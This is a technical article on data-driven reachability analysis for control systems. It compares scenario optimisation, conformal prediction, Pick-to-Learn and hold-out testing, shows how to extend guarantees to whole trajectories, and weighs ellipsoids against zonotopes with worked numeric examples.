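
For $S$ = 1,047 and β = 10⁻⁹, the formula gives about 0.000023. But under the exact law, 1,047 samples cannot support anything below 0.0196, even if the analyst discards none of them. The formula also implies discarding a negative number of samples, so it should not be used. The equivalence it was meant to express holds without it, because dropping the same $r$ largest scores gives the same threshold, whatever the procedure is called.

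A second experiment in the paper, also with 1,047 samples, appears to favour scenario optimisation, but it compares sets with different guarantees. The conformal set shrank the ellipsoid's volume by 3.2 and the scenario program shrank it by only 0.2. At β = 10⁻⁹, the bound is about 10% for the conformal set and 5% for the scenario set. The scenario program also discarded only six runs, because Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak took the number from a conservative approximation, while the exact law would have allowed 15. Their conclusion that scenario optimisation does the same job with fewer samples therefore doesn't follow, since with one unknown the two are the same method.

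### Calibrating more than one number

Split conformal prediction calibrates only the size of the set, so its shape must come from separate runs. Lützow and colleagues instead calibrate several parameters together in a scenario program, so the same runs determine the shape, the size and the guarantee.

Their first variant discards runs in rounds, $d$ at a time, where $d$ is the number of unknowns. Each round solves the program and removes its support scenarios, plus others chosen by a fixed rule if there are fewer than $d$. After ρ rounds (ρ is a count here, not a penalty), the failure probability is at most $\mathrm{Bin}(d(\rho+1)-1,N,\varepsilon)$. This is ordinary split conformal prediction when there is one unknown, and Campi and Garatti's 2008 theorem when there are no rounds.

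Fixing the removal rule in advance eliminates the large factor that comes from letting analysts choose freely which runs to discard. For the exoskeleton's free ellipsoid, one round removes 27 runs and needs about 2,180 runs in total at ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, compared with about 2,280 when the engineers could drop any ten runs. Some of the 27 removals are wasted, though, because an ellipsoid with 11 support scenarios benefits only from removing those 11, and the other 16 only bring the total up to the required number. In experiments with ellipsoids and sets in several pieces, this variant met its target coverage and varied less between calibration samples than methods that split the data. Its sets were smaller or about the same size in most settings.

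### Pick-to-Learn: using every run twice

The discarding variant needs a convex program, and wait-and-judge needs a fitting method whose support scenarios someone can find in reasonable time. A neural network or a long chain of heuristics offers neither. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* deals with this by wrapping a loop around whatever fitting method the analyst likes:

1. Start with an initial set and an empty list $T$.
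2. Find the run, among those not in $T$, that lies furthest outside the current set by some fixed measure.
3. Add it to $T$ and fit a new set using only the runs in $T$.
4. Repeat until every run not in $T$ lies inside.

The final set depends on the few runs in $T$. All the others are consistent with it, so they serve as a kind of test, although nobody set them aside beforehand. The guarantee comes from Garatti and Campi's wait-and-judge equation, with the length of $T$ in place of the number of support scenarios.

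The equation applies because the loop has a property called *preference*. Deleting a run that the loop never picked would leave the list $T$ unchanged. A new run that falls outside the final set, however, would have changed $T$. The violation probability is therefore at most the probability that one more run changes $T$, which the equation bounds. The fitting method can be anything.

*Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) proves that no better bound is possible from preference alone. The paper constructs an artificial selection rule on random numbers between 0 and 1. The rule keeps the smallest numbers as long as each lies below a threshold just above the corresponding value of the bound. Whenever it stops early, the true probability of change exceeds the bound by a tiny margin, and the chance of stopping early can be made arbitrarily close to β. A sharper bound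 may still exist for a particular problem, such as the smallest ellipsoid, but it would have to use some property of the problem other than preference.

The Pick-to-Learn paper tests its method on the same Duffing oscillator, with 2,000 runs and β = 0.01. The estimated reachable set is the region where a polynomial fitted to the data stays below a threshold. The loop built its first set from 200 runs and then picked from the other 1,800. The average ε was 0.034, which corresponds to about 36 picked runs.

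The test-set and conformal methods each tried nine splits and kept the smallest set whose bound met the ε that Pick-to-Learn reached, about 3.4%. The median volume over 20,000 repetitions was 0.3616 for Pick-to-Learn, 0.4063 for the test set and 0.4101 for conformal prediction, so Pick-to-Learn's set was 11 to 12% smaller. It also missed fewer of 500,000 fresh runs. The other two methods even had a slight advantage, because choosing the best of nine splits without correction lowers their confidence from 0.99 to 0.91. But the experiment compared the methods only at Pick-to-Learn's ε, so it doesn't show which can certify the lowest ε. With 1,000 test runs and no misses, a hold-out test at β = 0.01 certifies 0.5%.

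An extended version lets the analyst stop the loop early. Some runs then remain outside the estimated set, and the bound uses their number plus the length of $T$. The analyst can also compare all the stopping points and keep the best, but must then divide β by the number of runs.

### Choosing between them

When simulation takes little compute, hold-out testing is usually the better choice. The analyst fits the set to a reasonable number of runs and uses the remaining runs for testing. As $M$ grows, the bound approaches the set's true violation probability, as with the exoskeleton's 1.0%. Wait-and-judge can improve its bound only by solving a larger program. Testing also works for sets from any source, including hand-drawn ones.

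When data are scarce, however, holding runs back for testing is wasteful if the fit is a convex program with few support scenarios. If the exoskeleton engineers could collect only 1,510 runs and the free ellipsoid had 11 support scenarios, wait-and-judge would use all the runs to bound the probability of a new run ending outside the ellipsoid at 3.28%. If they instead used 755 runs for fitting and 755 for testing, about 11 of the test runs would typically end outside, and binomial tail inversion would give a bound of about 5.9%. Getting down to 3.0% would take a further 1,510 runs used only for testing. For fitting methods that are not convex, Pick-to-Learn similarly avoids holding out runs, and it usually needs dozens of refits where wait-and-judge needs thousands.

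Some analysts need a set that contains every recorded run, perhaps because a regulator will ask about any run outside it. Scenario programs without discarding and the basic form of Pick-to-Learn produce such a set automatically. With hold-out testing, the analyst has to enlarge the set afterwards to include any test runs it missed, while keeping the original bound.

Conformal prediction is most useful when an estimate has about the right shape but the wrong size. The oscillator set fitted to ten runs is an extreme example. Hold-out testing certifies only that it misses at most 77.6% of new runs, whereas conformal calibration would expand it to the chosen coverage. Because its shape is based on ten runs, the expanded set would probably be much larger than necessary.

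## How is the guarantee extended to a whole trajectory?

Devonport and Arcak fitted three ellipsoids to three moments of the same movement, and each guarantee allows up to 5% of new runs to fall outside its ellipsoid. Together, they allow up to 15% of new runs to leave at least one ellipsoid. A patient can fall halfway up even if the run is inside the ellipsoids for the other two moments, so the guarantee should cover the whole movement.

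### Twenty-six sets at 95%

The two-state test system of Pantazis and Chong has a horizon of 25, or 26 steps including the start. If each of the 26 estimated sets misses exactly 5% of trajectories, the probability that a trajectory leaves the tube can be anything from 5% to 100%. It is 5% if every set misses the same trajectories, and 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%, if the misses at different steps are independent. It is 100% if no two of the first 20 sets miss the same trajectory, because every trajectory is then outside at one of those steps.

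Without further information, an analyst can only add up the sets' probabilities of missing, which is called a *union bound* or Boole's inequality. To keep the tube's miss probability to at most 5%, each of the 26 sets may then miss with a probability of at most 5%/26, or 0.19%. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) divides the failure probability in this way to predict where moving agents will be. Even for average coverage, conformal prediction needs at least 519 calibration trajectories to give a bounded region at a level of 0.19%, compared with 19 at a level of 5%.

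### One trajectory, one scenario

The alternative is to bound the violation probability of the whole tube directly:

$$V = P\{x_k \notin \hat R_k \text{ for at least one } k = 0,\dots,T\}.$$

The relaxed program of Pantazis and Chong already covers whole trajectories, since its constraint for each trajectory applies to the largest value of $g_k(x_k,\theta_k)$ over all steps. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so the scenario theorems apply unchanged, with a trajectory in place of an end state.

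The guarantee holds even when the steps of a trajectory depend on each other, because the proofs multiply probabilities only across runs. For example, in their paper on noisy sensors, Pantazis and Chong record the largest noise value in each of $N$ runs and take the largest of these $N$ values as the bound. The bound is the only unknown, like the radius of the ball around a fixed centre, so 405 runs are enough for ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, whether a run has 26 steps or 26,000.

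### The count for 26 ellipses

An ellipse has five unknowns, so a tube of 26 free ellipses has $d$ = 130. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, Devonport and Arcak's formula gives 4,769 trajectories (the exact sum gives about 4,170). With a union bound, each step has its own program with five unknowns, but ε and β must both be divided by 26. The formula then gives 23,841 trajectories in total, because all 26 programs can use the same ones.

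The factor of five comes from the logarithm. In the joint program, $\ln(1/\beta) + d$ is 20.7 + 130, or about 151. In the separate programs, the corresponding total is 26 × (24.0 + 5), or about 754. Both totals include the 130 unknowns, but the union bound counts the logarithmic term 26 times. The joint program's advantage shrinks when the shape has more unknowns. With six states, the joint program needs 22,867 trajectories and the union bound needs 41,939.

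Without slack variables, the two approaches nevertheless produce the same tube, because nothing in the joint program links one step to another. An analyst can therefore fit the 26 ellipses separately, even in parallel, and still claim the joint guarantee. For a tube fitted to 4,769 trajectories, the joint theorem bounds the probability that a new trajectory leaves the tube at 5%, whereas the union bound gives 25%. Relaxing the program with slack variables links the steps, because each trajectory has one slack variable for its whole length.

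### Tubes with fewer unknowns

The number of unknowns still grows with every step if each set has its own parameters. The table gives the number of samples that simpler tubes need for the same system, calculated with the same formula.

| Tube over 26 steps | Unknowns | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Free ellipse at each step | 130 | 4,769 |
| Prescribed shape, free centre and size at each step | 78 | 3,124 |
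| One free ellipse shape and size for all steps, free centres | 55 | 2,396 |
| Prescribed tube, one common scale | 1 | 688 (exactly 405) |

Pantazis and Chong use prescribed shapes for their ellipsoids and zonotopes. Sharing one ellipse across all steps works badly if the reachable set grows or shrinks a lot, because the ellipse has to be large enough for the step where the set is largest. A prescribed tube avoids this, but its centres and proportions have to be chosen before drawing the trajectories that provide the guarantee. A few hundred separate pilot runs can be used to choose the centres and proportions.

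In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to predictors of pedestrian and aircraft motion. They give each trajectory the score $\max_t \alpha_t R_t$, where $R_t$ is the prediction error at step $t$ and $\alpha_t$ is a weight. Errors usually grow with time, so without weights the last steps would usually determine the maximum, and the regions for the first steps would be far too large. They use one part of the data to choose the weights and the other to compute a single threshold $C$. The region at step $t$ has radius $C/\alpha_t$.

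How much this saves depends on how closely the steps move together. Calafiore (2026), in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, measured it for a controller that repeatedly plans 15 steps ahead for a cart-like system with a position and a speed. The tube contains the prediction errors, so it shows how far the cart may stray from its planned path. One set of 2,500 trajectories fixed the tube's proportions and another fixed its scale. Calafiore discarded the 100 highest scores, which guarantees a violation rate of at most 4.71% at β = 0.05. The comparison tube has a separate limit for each of the 30 combinations of step and coordinate, joined by a union bound. Both tubes aim at a 5% violation rate, and Calafiore measured their true rates on 80,000 fresh trajectories.

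| Share of main disturbance common to all steps | Violations, joint tube | Violations, union bound | Joint tube's area saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67% | 2.54% | 31% |
| 0.60 | 3.92% | 1.14% | 45% |
| 0.95 | 4.09% | 0.60% | 66% |

When one gust affects all 15 steps, the same few trajectories are extreme throughout, and the union bound counts them again at every step. If anything, the comparison favours the union bound, because its limits are plain sample quantiles without a confidence guarantee. But the benefit to the controller was much smaller than the saving in area. With 85% of the main disturbance shared, the controller could start from 407 of 475 test states instead of 395, and its running cost was less than 1% lower.

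### The hold-out tube

Hold-out testing works for a tube just as it does for a set. Dietrich and colleagues tried it on a two-state linear system whose trajectories spiral in towards the origin over ten time units. They fitted a tube, with one disk per time instant, to 1,500 trajectories and tested it on 1,500 more. Of these, 138 (9.2%) left the disk at one or more instants, which gives ε = 0.144 at β = 10⁻⁹. The whole calculation took just under five minutes. They did not try wait-and-judge, which would have required refitting the tube once for every trajectory.

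The test accounts for only about five of the 14.4 percentage points. The rest is the tube's own miss rate, which is surprisingly high for such an easy system. The dynamics only shrink and rotate the starting square, and the smallest disk around the sampled states shrinks and rotates with it, so the same two or three trajectories lie on its boundary at every time. By the leave-one-out argument, a tube of smallest disks fitted to 1,500 trajectories misses on average at most 3/1,501 of new ones, or 0.2%. About three test trajectories would have left such a tube, and ε would have been about 0.02.

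The fitting program is the likely cause of the violations. As printed, its constraint requires the sum of a bump function's values over all time instants to exceed a threshold. A trajectory can satisfy this by passing close to the centre of one disk, even if it is outside all the others. Requiring the threshold at each instant separately, as Pantazis and Chong's maximum does, should remove most of the 138 violations. Dietrich and colleagues suggest reducing the violations at later times by adjusting a penalty that pulls the disk sizes towards their average. But if the constraint held at every instant, no training trajectory would be outside the disks, and the penalty could only make them larger than necessary. The bound of 0.144 is valid despite the violations.

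### Between the recorded steps

A tube fitted to recorded states gives no guarantee for the times between them. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels one metre between recordings taken every 0.1 seconds. It could therefore drive through a post half a metre wide without any recorded position falling inside the post.

With a simulator, the simplest remedy is to record the state more often. For a prescribed tube with one scale, this needs no more trajectories, because the simulator can compute the score at each of its internal steps and return only the largest. But for a tube of free ellipses, each extra recorded time adds five unknowns.

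If the hardware records at a fixed rate, the analyst needs a limit on how fast the state can change. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) proves that, when the speed never exceeds $M$ and the records are δ apart, the state stays safe between records if every recorded state is at least $M\delta$ inside the safe region. For the vehicle, this margin is one metre, but half a metre is enough because no moment is more than half an interval from the nearest record. Equivalently, the analyst can enlarge each set in the tube by half a metre in every direction.

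Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, deal with the same gap for a *barrier certificate*. This is a function that is at most zero on the starting states and positive on the unsafe states, and that rises too slowly along a trajectory to get from one to the other within the horizon. They require the rise between records to be slower still, by a margin of

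$$\bar t\, M_f\,(M_B L_f + M_f L_B).$$

Here $\bar t$ is the longest gap between records, $M_f$ is the highest speed, and $L_f$ bounds how quickly the velocity changes from one state to another. $M_B$ and $L_B$ bound the certificate's slope and how quickly that slope changes. With this margin, the ε obtained from the records also holds for the continuous motion.

A black-box system does not come with these limits, so the analyst has to know them from physics, as with a motor's top speed. Estimating them from the same runs would add an error that ε does not cover. Methods that use the system's equations can calculate the enlargement. *Tight Continuous-Time Reachtubes for Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2018) expands each set just enough to include all states up to the next time step. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven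 Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) starts with coarse steps and tries a finer one only where the safety check fails.

### From a tube to a safety verdict

The safety argument for a single set also applies to a tube. If no set in the tube overlaps the unsafe region for its step, then with confidence 1 − β, the probability that a new trajectory is unsafe at one or more recorded steps is at most ε. The unsafe region can move between steps, for example when it represents another vehicle.

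*Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a planner that uses such a tube as a margin. It enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal by the tube's radius at each step, and plans a path for the tube's centre alone. Every trajectory that stays in the tube then avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal.

The guarantee covers one run. At ε = 0.05, the probability that at least one of 20 independent runs leaves the tube can be as high as 64%. Calafiore's bound for repeated use is ε times the number of times the controller plans, and it holds even though the planning periods overlap. A machine in daily use therefore needs a much smaller ε than one that runs once.

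### Counting unsafe runs instead

An analyst who only wants to know how often the system becomes unsafe can count the unsafe runs and apply binomial tail inversion, without computing a set, choosing its shape or running a solver. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, compared this method with training a neural network as a barrier certificate, using 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵. Like a tube, a certificate is an intermediate object used to prove safety. On a system that is always safe, counting gave ε = 0.011 in six seconds, and the certificate gave 0.044 in about two hours. When they enlarged the unsafe region so that 1.3% of runs entered it, counting gave 0.038 in about four seconds, and the certificate gave 0.387 after nine hours.

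A tube has the same disadvantage, because its violation probability includes every trajectory that leaves it, even in a harmless direction. If all 4,769 trajectories for the 26 ellipses were safe, counting unsafe runs alone would bound the probability of an unsafe run at 0.43%, compared with the tube's a priori bound of 5%.

Counting, however, requires the analyst to fix the unsafe region before looking at the trajectories. For example, no recorded run enters a region that covers the whole plane except for a tiny disk around each recorded state, but the next run almost certainly will. Placing a second robot wherever the first was never observed is a milder version of this mistake. The tube's guarantee holds for all regions outside the tube at once, including any chosen after seeing the tube. An engineer can therefore give the tube to a colleague who has no access to the simulator and does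 not yet know where the obstacles will be.

Checking a list of regions fixed in advance does not require a tube, even if the list is long. With 1,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁹, if no run enters a given region, the probability that a new run enters it is bounded by 2.05%. With a thousand such regions, splitting β equally gives each a failure probability of 10⁻¹², and the bound for each region rises only to 2.73%.

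A tube also shows when and where trajectories come closest to the unsafe region, whereas a count of zero unsafe trajectories does not distinguish a system with a wide margin from one that only just avoids an accident. An analyst who tests a tube on fresh trajectories can use the same runs to count both the trajectories that leave the tube and those that become unsafe.

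## Ellipsoids or zonotopes: which shape serves better?

A poorly chosen shape makes the estimated set larger than necessary but does not weaken the guarantee. Most analysts choose between ellipsoids and zonotopes. The solver can rotate and stretch an ellipsoid to fit the data, but the analyst has to choose a zonotope's directions in advance.

### A mapped ball and a mapped cube

Kousik, Dai and Gao (2021), in *Ellipsotopes*, build both shapes in the same way. They take a standard body, map it linearly into the state space and shift it to a centre $c$. A ball gives an ellipsoid and a cube gives a zonotope:

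$$E = \{c + G\zeta : \|\zeta\|_2 \le 1\}, \qquad Z = \{c + \zeta_1 g_1 + \dots + \zeta_m g_m : |\zeta_j| \le a_j\}.$$

The vectors $g_1, \dots, g_m$ are the zonotope's *generators*, and $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are its *half-widths*. A zonotope can have more generators than the system has states. In the plane, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a box. Adding a third generator, (1, −1), slides the box back and forth along a diagonal, sweeping out a hexagon. Every zonotope has flat faces and is symmetric about its centre, and in the plane each edge is parallel to a generator.

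### The programs

The free ellipsoid around end states $z_1, \dots, z_N$ comes from Devonport and Arcak's log-determinant program, which minimises $-\log\det A$ subject to $\|Az_i - b\|_2 \le 1$.

An ellipsoid of fixed form has a prescribed matrix $H$, and the solver chooses only its centre and a scale factor $s$:

$$\min_{c,s}\ s \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|H(z_i - c)\|_2 \le s.$$

If $H$ is the identity matrix, this is the smallest ball around the data. For a zonotope with given generators, the solver chooses the centre and the half-widths:

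$$\min_{c,a,\zeta}\ \sum_{j=1}^m a_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i = c + \sum_{j=1}^m \zeta_{ij}\,g_j,\quad |\zeta_{ij}| \le a_j.$$

All the constraints hold for $i = 1, \dots, N$. Pantazis and Chong use these programs for their relaxed tubes.

The zonotope program contains a coefficient $\zeta_{ij}$ for every run and every generator. With 1,000 runs, three generators and 26 time steps, that makes 78,000 coefficients, and the scenario bounds would be useless if each one counted towards $d$. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) proves that they do not count in a linear program of the same kind. A choice of $(c, a)$ satisfies the constraints of run $i$ if *some* coefficients express $z_i$. The choices that do so form a convex polyhedron, because they are the projection of one, and no other run affects it. The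 scenario program therefore has only the centre and half-widths as variables, so $d = n + m$.

The coefficients can also be eliminated by hand. If the generators span the state space, a point $z$ lies in the zonotope exactly when

$$|h\cdot(z - c)| \le \sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,|h\cdot g_j|$$

for every direction $h$ that is perpendicular to $n-1$ independent generators. The generators are fixed, so these directions are fixed too, and each inequality is linear in $c$ and $a$. The data matter only through the largest and smallest sampled value of $h\cdot z$ in each direction, just as for a box. In six dimensions, 12 generators give at most 792 directions. The linear program then has 18 unknowns and 1,584 constraints, however many runs there are.

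### Why the generators have to be fixed

If the solver also chose the generators, each constraint would contain the product of an unknown generator and an unknown coefficient, and the program would no longer be convex. For example, the square with corners at (±1, ±1) has generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), with both half-widths equal to 1, and swapping the generators gives the same square. Averaging these two descriptions makes both generators (0.5, 0.5), which collapses the square to a line segment that does not contain the corner (1, −1).

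Devonport and Arcak's program avoids this problem because $Az_i$ is the product of an unknown matrix and a known sample. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls sets in this form *normotopes* and notes that they match the generator form when the matrix is square and invertible. With the maximum norm instead of the Euclidean one, the program therefore fits a zonotope with $n$ generators, and the solver chooses their directions. It cannot produce every such zonotope, because $A$ must be symmetric and positive definite. For example, a square turned by 45 degrees would need $A$ to be a scaled rotation or reflection. The only such matrix that is symmetric and positive definite is a multiple of the identity, which gives an upright square.

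Minimising the exact volume of a zonotope also destroys convexity. *Analytical Volume Analysis for the Finite-time Controllable Region* (2022) gives the volume as a sum of absolute determinants over all groups of $n$ generators. That formula lets coefficients run from 0 to 1, so for coefficients between $-a_j$ and $a_j$ it becomes

$$\mathrm{Vol}(Z) = 2^n \sum_{J}\,|\det G_J| \prod_{j\in J} a_j,$$

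where $G_J$ contains the generators in group $J$. With 12 generators in six dimensions, the sum has 924 terms. As *On the Log-submodularity for zonoids* (2026) explains, the volume of such a sum of bodies is a polynomial of degree $n$ in their scales. For a box in the plane the polynomial is $4a_1a_2$. The half-widths (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give an area of 0, but the point halfway between them, (1, 1), gives 4. A convex function could not exceed 0 there. Taking the logarithm makes the ellipsoid's volume convex, but $\log a_1 + \log a_2$ is concave.

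The usual substitute, the sum of the half-widths, depends on how long the analyst makes the generators. Suppose two runs end at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the generators are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The solver uses only the diagonal generator, for a sum of 1, and returns a line segment. If the analyst writes the diagonal generator as (0.25, 0.25), the same segment has a sum of 4. The solver then returns a square with an area of 4, because its sum is only 2. Multiplying each half-width by the length of its generator removes this effect. Lützow and colleagues instead apply several random rotations to the set and add up the half-widths of the resulting bounding boxes. This sum is still linear in the unknowns.

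### What each shape costs

The next table compares the shapes for a single time step. The number of runs comes from Devonport and Arcak's formula, with six states, ε = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁹ and 12 generators for the zonotope. $V_n$ is the volume of the unit ball.

| Shape | Unknowns | Runs, six states | Optimisation problem | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | $n+1$ | 878 | Second-order cone program | $V_n r^n$ |
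| Ellipsoid of fixed form | $n+1$ | 878 | Second-order cone program | $V_n s^n/\det H$ |
| Axis-aligned box | $2n$ | 1,036 | Only minima and maxima | $2^n a_1\cdots a_n$ |
| Zonotope, $m$ given generators | $n+m$ | 1,226 | Linear program | Sum of determinants |
| Free ellipsoid | $n(n+3)/2$ | 1,510 | Log-determinant program | $V_n/\det A$ |

A second-order cone program is a convex program with constraints on Euclidean lengths. Standard solvers handle it almost as easily as a linear program.

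The fitted set can be used to check safety. Suppose the unsafe region is a half-space $h\cdot x \ge t$, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The set lies outside this region if the largest value of $h\cdot x$ over the set is below $t$. Ellipsoids and zonotopes both have a short formula for that value.

| Shape | Largest value of $h\cdot x$ | After a linear map | Sum with a set of the same kind |
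|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | $h\cdot c + r\lVert h\rVert_2$ | Ellipsoid | Ball, radii add |
| Ellipsoid of fixed form | $h\cdot c + s\lVert H^{-1}h\rVert_2$ | Ellipsoid | Ellipsoid only if the proportions match |
| Axis-aligned box | $h\cdot c + \sum_j a_j\lvert h_j\rvert$ | Zonotope | Box, half-widths add |
| Zonotope | $h\cdot c + \sum_j a_j\lvert h\cdot g_j\rvert$ | Zonotope with mapped generators | Zonotope with both lists of generators |
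| Free ellipsoid | $h\cdot A^{-1}b + \lVert A^{-1}h\rVert_2$ | Ellipsoid | Ellipsoid only if the proportions match |

The last column refers to the *Minkowski sum*, which contains every sum of a point from one set and a point from the other.

### One wall, five shapes

The six end states that gave the hand-worked box earlier show how these formulas behave. The box has its centre at (0.15, 0.10) and half-widths of 0.35 and 0.30. A hexagon with the generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) also has to respect the range of $x_1 + x_2$, which runs from −0.20 to 0.70 in the data. The three directions give

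$$a_1 + a_3 \ge 0.35, \qquad a_2 + a_3 \ge 0.30, \qquad a_1 + a_2 \ge 0.45.$$

Adding them shows that the half-widths total at least 0.55. The solution has the same centre as the box and half-widths of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to exactly 0.55.

Suppose that the unsafe region is $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0.8$, so $h$ = (1, 1). The largest value of $x_1 + x_2$ on the hexagon is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.70, where the last term is zero because (1, −1) is parallel to the region's boundary. The hexagon therefore avoids the unsafe region, but the box reaches 0.90 and enters it. The table also includes the smallest disc, the smallest ellipse and an octagon with the additional generator (1, 1).

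| Shape | Unknowns | Area | Largest $x_1+x_2$ | Largest $x_1-x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 3 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Box | 4 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Ellipse | 5 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Hexagon | 5 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Octagon | 6 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| The six end states | | | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The ellipse has a smaller area than the hexagon and the disc, but it is the only one of the three that crosses the wall. Minimising volume does not account for the direction in which the danger lies. If the wall were $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0.6$ instead, the hexagon would cross it, because none of its edges runs parallel to that wall, and the ellipse would stay clear. The octagon has edges parallel to both walls and reaches no further than the data in either direction.

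The octagon's program has many solutions with the same total half-width of 0.40, and weighting by generator length selects the one in the table. The scenario theorems need a unique solution, but ties are common in linear programs. Lützow and colleagues break them with a fixed random change to the objective, of relative size 10⁻⁴.

A safe region bounded by several walls takes one such check per wall. Other safe regions can be harder for zonotopes. To confirm that a zonotope lies inside an ellipsoid, for example, one can test every corner, since a convex function takes its maximum over a polytope at a corner. *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (2024) uses this argument for polytopes with few corners. But a zonotope with 12 generators in six dimensions can have 2,048 corners. Diaconescu, Stoican and colleagues avoid listing corners for that reason in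 *Zonotope-Based Elastic Tube Model Predictive Control* (2025), and instead test whether one zonotope lies inside another with conditions that are linear in the half-widths. The test can miss some zonotopes that do fit, but it can be included directly in a larger linear program. They also note that ellipsoids tend to be conservative in tube-based controllers and require quadratic constraints.

### Do maps and sums matter here?

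Set propagation relies on linear maps and Minkowski sums. For a linear system, each step multiplies the current set by a matrix and then adds the set of possible disturbances. Zonotopes allow both operations to be done exactly, but the list of generators grows after each step. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so an ellipsoidal method has to enclose it in a larger one at every step, and Kousik and colleagues warn that the estimates can quickly become conservative. *Smallest Ellipsoid Containing p-Sum of Ellipsoids with Application to Reachability Analysis* (2018) studies how to find the smallest such enclosure.

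Scenario optimisation avoids this accumulation because it fits the set for step 20 to states sampled at step 20, without propagating the set for step 19. An important reason for preferring zonotopes in model-based work therefore mostly doesn't apply here. It applies again when someone processes the fitted set further, for example to add a margin for what happens between recorded steps. A margin of 0.05 in each coordinate raises the hexagon's first two half-widths from 0.25 and 0.20 to 0.30 and 0.25, but an ellipse with the same margin is no longer an ellipse. The violation bound still holds after a linear map or an enlargement.

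### Cubes, balls and the missing corners

In six dimensions, if the true end states fill a cube, the smallest ellipsoid that contains them is a ball through the cube's corners, with about 17 times the cube's volume. If the states fill a ball, an upright cube fitted around it has about 12 times the ball's volume.

| Dimension | Smallest ball around a cube | Smallest cube around a ball | Cube and ball that each hold 95% of a Gaussian |
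|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.27 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 17.4 | 12.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 249 | 402 | 5.8 |

Each entry is the volume of the larger set divided by that of the smaller one, with the cube as the larger set in the last column. The sets differ less in how far they extend than in volume. In six dimensions, the ball around the cube extends 2.45 times as far as the cube along a coordinate axis, and the cube around the ball extends 2.45 times as far as the ball along a diagonal.

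In *Bridging Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Statistical Estimation via Constrained Matrix Convex Generators*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue against boxes for Gaussian noise using the ratio of a cube's volume to that of its inscribed ball. They report ratios of 1.27 in two dimensions, 6.08 in five and 310 in ten. The first two are correct, but their formula, $2^q/V_q$, gives 402 in ten dimensions.

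The ratio applies to a cube that encloses the whole ball, but a scenario set only has to contain a given probability. The cube's corners contain some of that probability, so a smaller cube is enough. A cube that holds 95% of a six-dimensional Gaussian has sides of only 5.26 standard deviations, and its volume is 2.1 times that of the ball with the same coverage. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the width of its boxes by the desired coverage, so the smaller factor applies. Conversely, if the end states are uniform in a six-dimensional cube, a centred ball that holds 95% of them has roughly three times the volume of the smallest set with that coverage, well below the factor of 17.

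Zonotopes suit bounded uncertainties, such as manufacturing tolerances or a starting box, and ellipsoids suit Gaussian ones. Over a long simulation, bounded uncertainties often combine into a nearly Gaussian distribution. The sum of 12 independent uniform disturbances is already close to Gaussian, even though it is still bounded by a box. In one tube, the set at step 0 may therefore be a box while the samples at step 25 look like an elliptical cloud, and the scenario theorems allow a different shape for each step.

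### The experiment with three shapes

Pantazis and Chong compared discs, fixed-form ellipses and zonotopes on their two-state system with a horizon of 25. They used 500 and 1,000 trajectories, with penalties ρ of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 7, and allowed for errors of up to 0.03 in each recorded coordinate. In every case, the measured share of new trajectories that left the tube was below the theoretical bound. The zonotopes gave tighter regions but often needed a larger ρ to contain the sampled trajectories and more trajectories to reach the same bound.

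This is partly because a zonotope has $2 + m$ unknowns per step, while a disc or fixed-form ellipse has three. More trajectories can therefore touch the zonotope's boundary, and each one that does raises the complexity and loosens the bound.

The printed programs suggest another cause. They apply the penalty at each of the 26 steps for discs and ellipses, but only once for zonotopes. For discs, at most $1/\rho$ trajectories therefore stay outside the tube, as with the interval fitted earlier, which allows two for ρ = 0.5, one for ρ = 1 and none for ρ = 2, 5 or 7. For zonotopes, widening every half-width by a small amount δ adds $26m\delta$ to the objective and reduces the penalty by only ρδ for each trajectory outside. With three generators, as many as 156 trajectories can stay outside for ρ = 0.5, and 11 for ρ = 7. A tube that leaves out 156 of 1,000 trajectories will be tighter than one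 that leaves out two, whatever its shape, and will have a weaker bound.

This may not be what happened, because Pantazis and Chong describe sets that grow with ρ for every shape, whereas the printed disc program would return the same tube for ρ = 2 and ρ = 5. Their code may weight the penalty differently. Even if every program counted ρ 26 times, though, it would have a different meaning for each shape. One unit of slack is a distance for a disc and a distance stretched by $H$ for an ellipse. For a zonotope, it widens all $m$ half-widths at once, so up to $m/\rho$ trajectories could stay outside.

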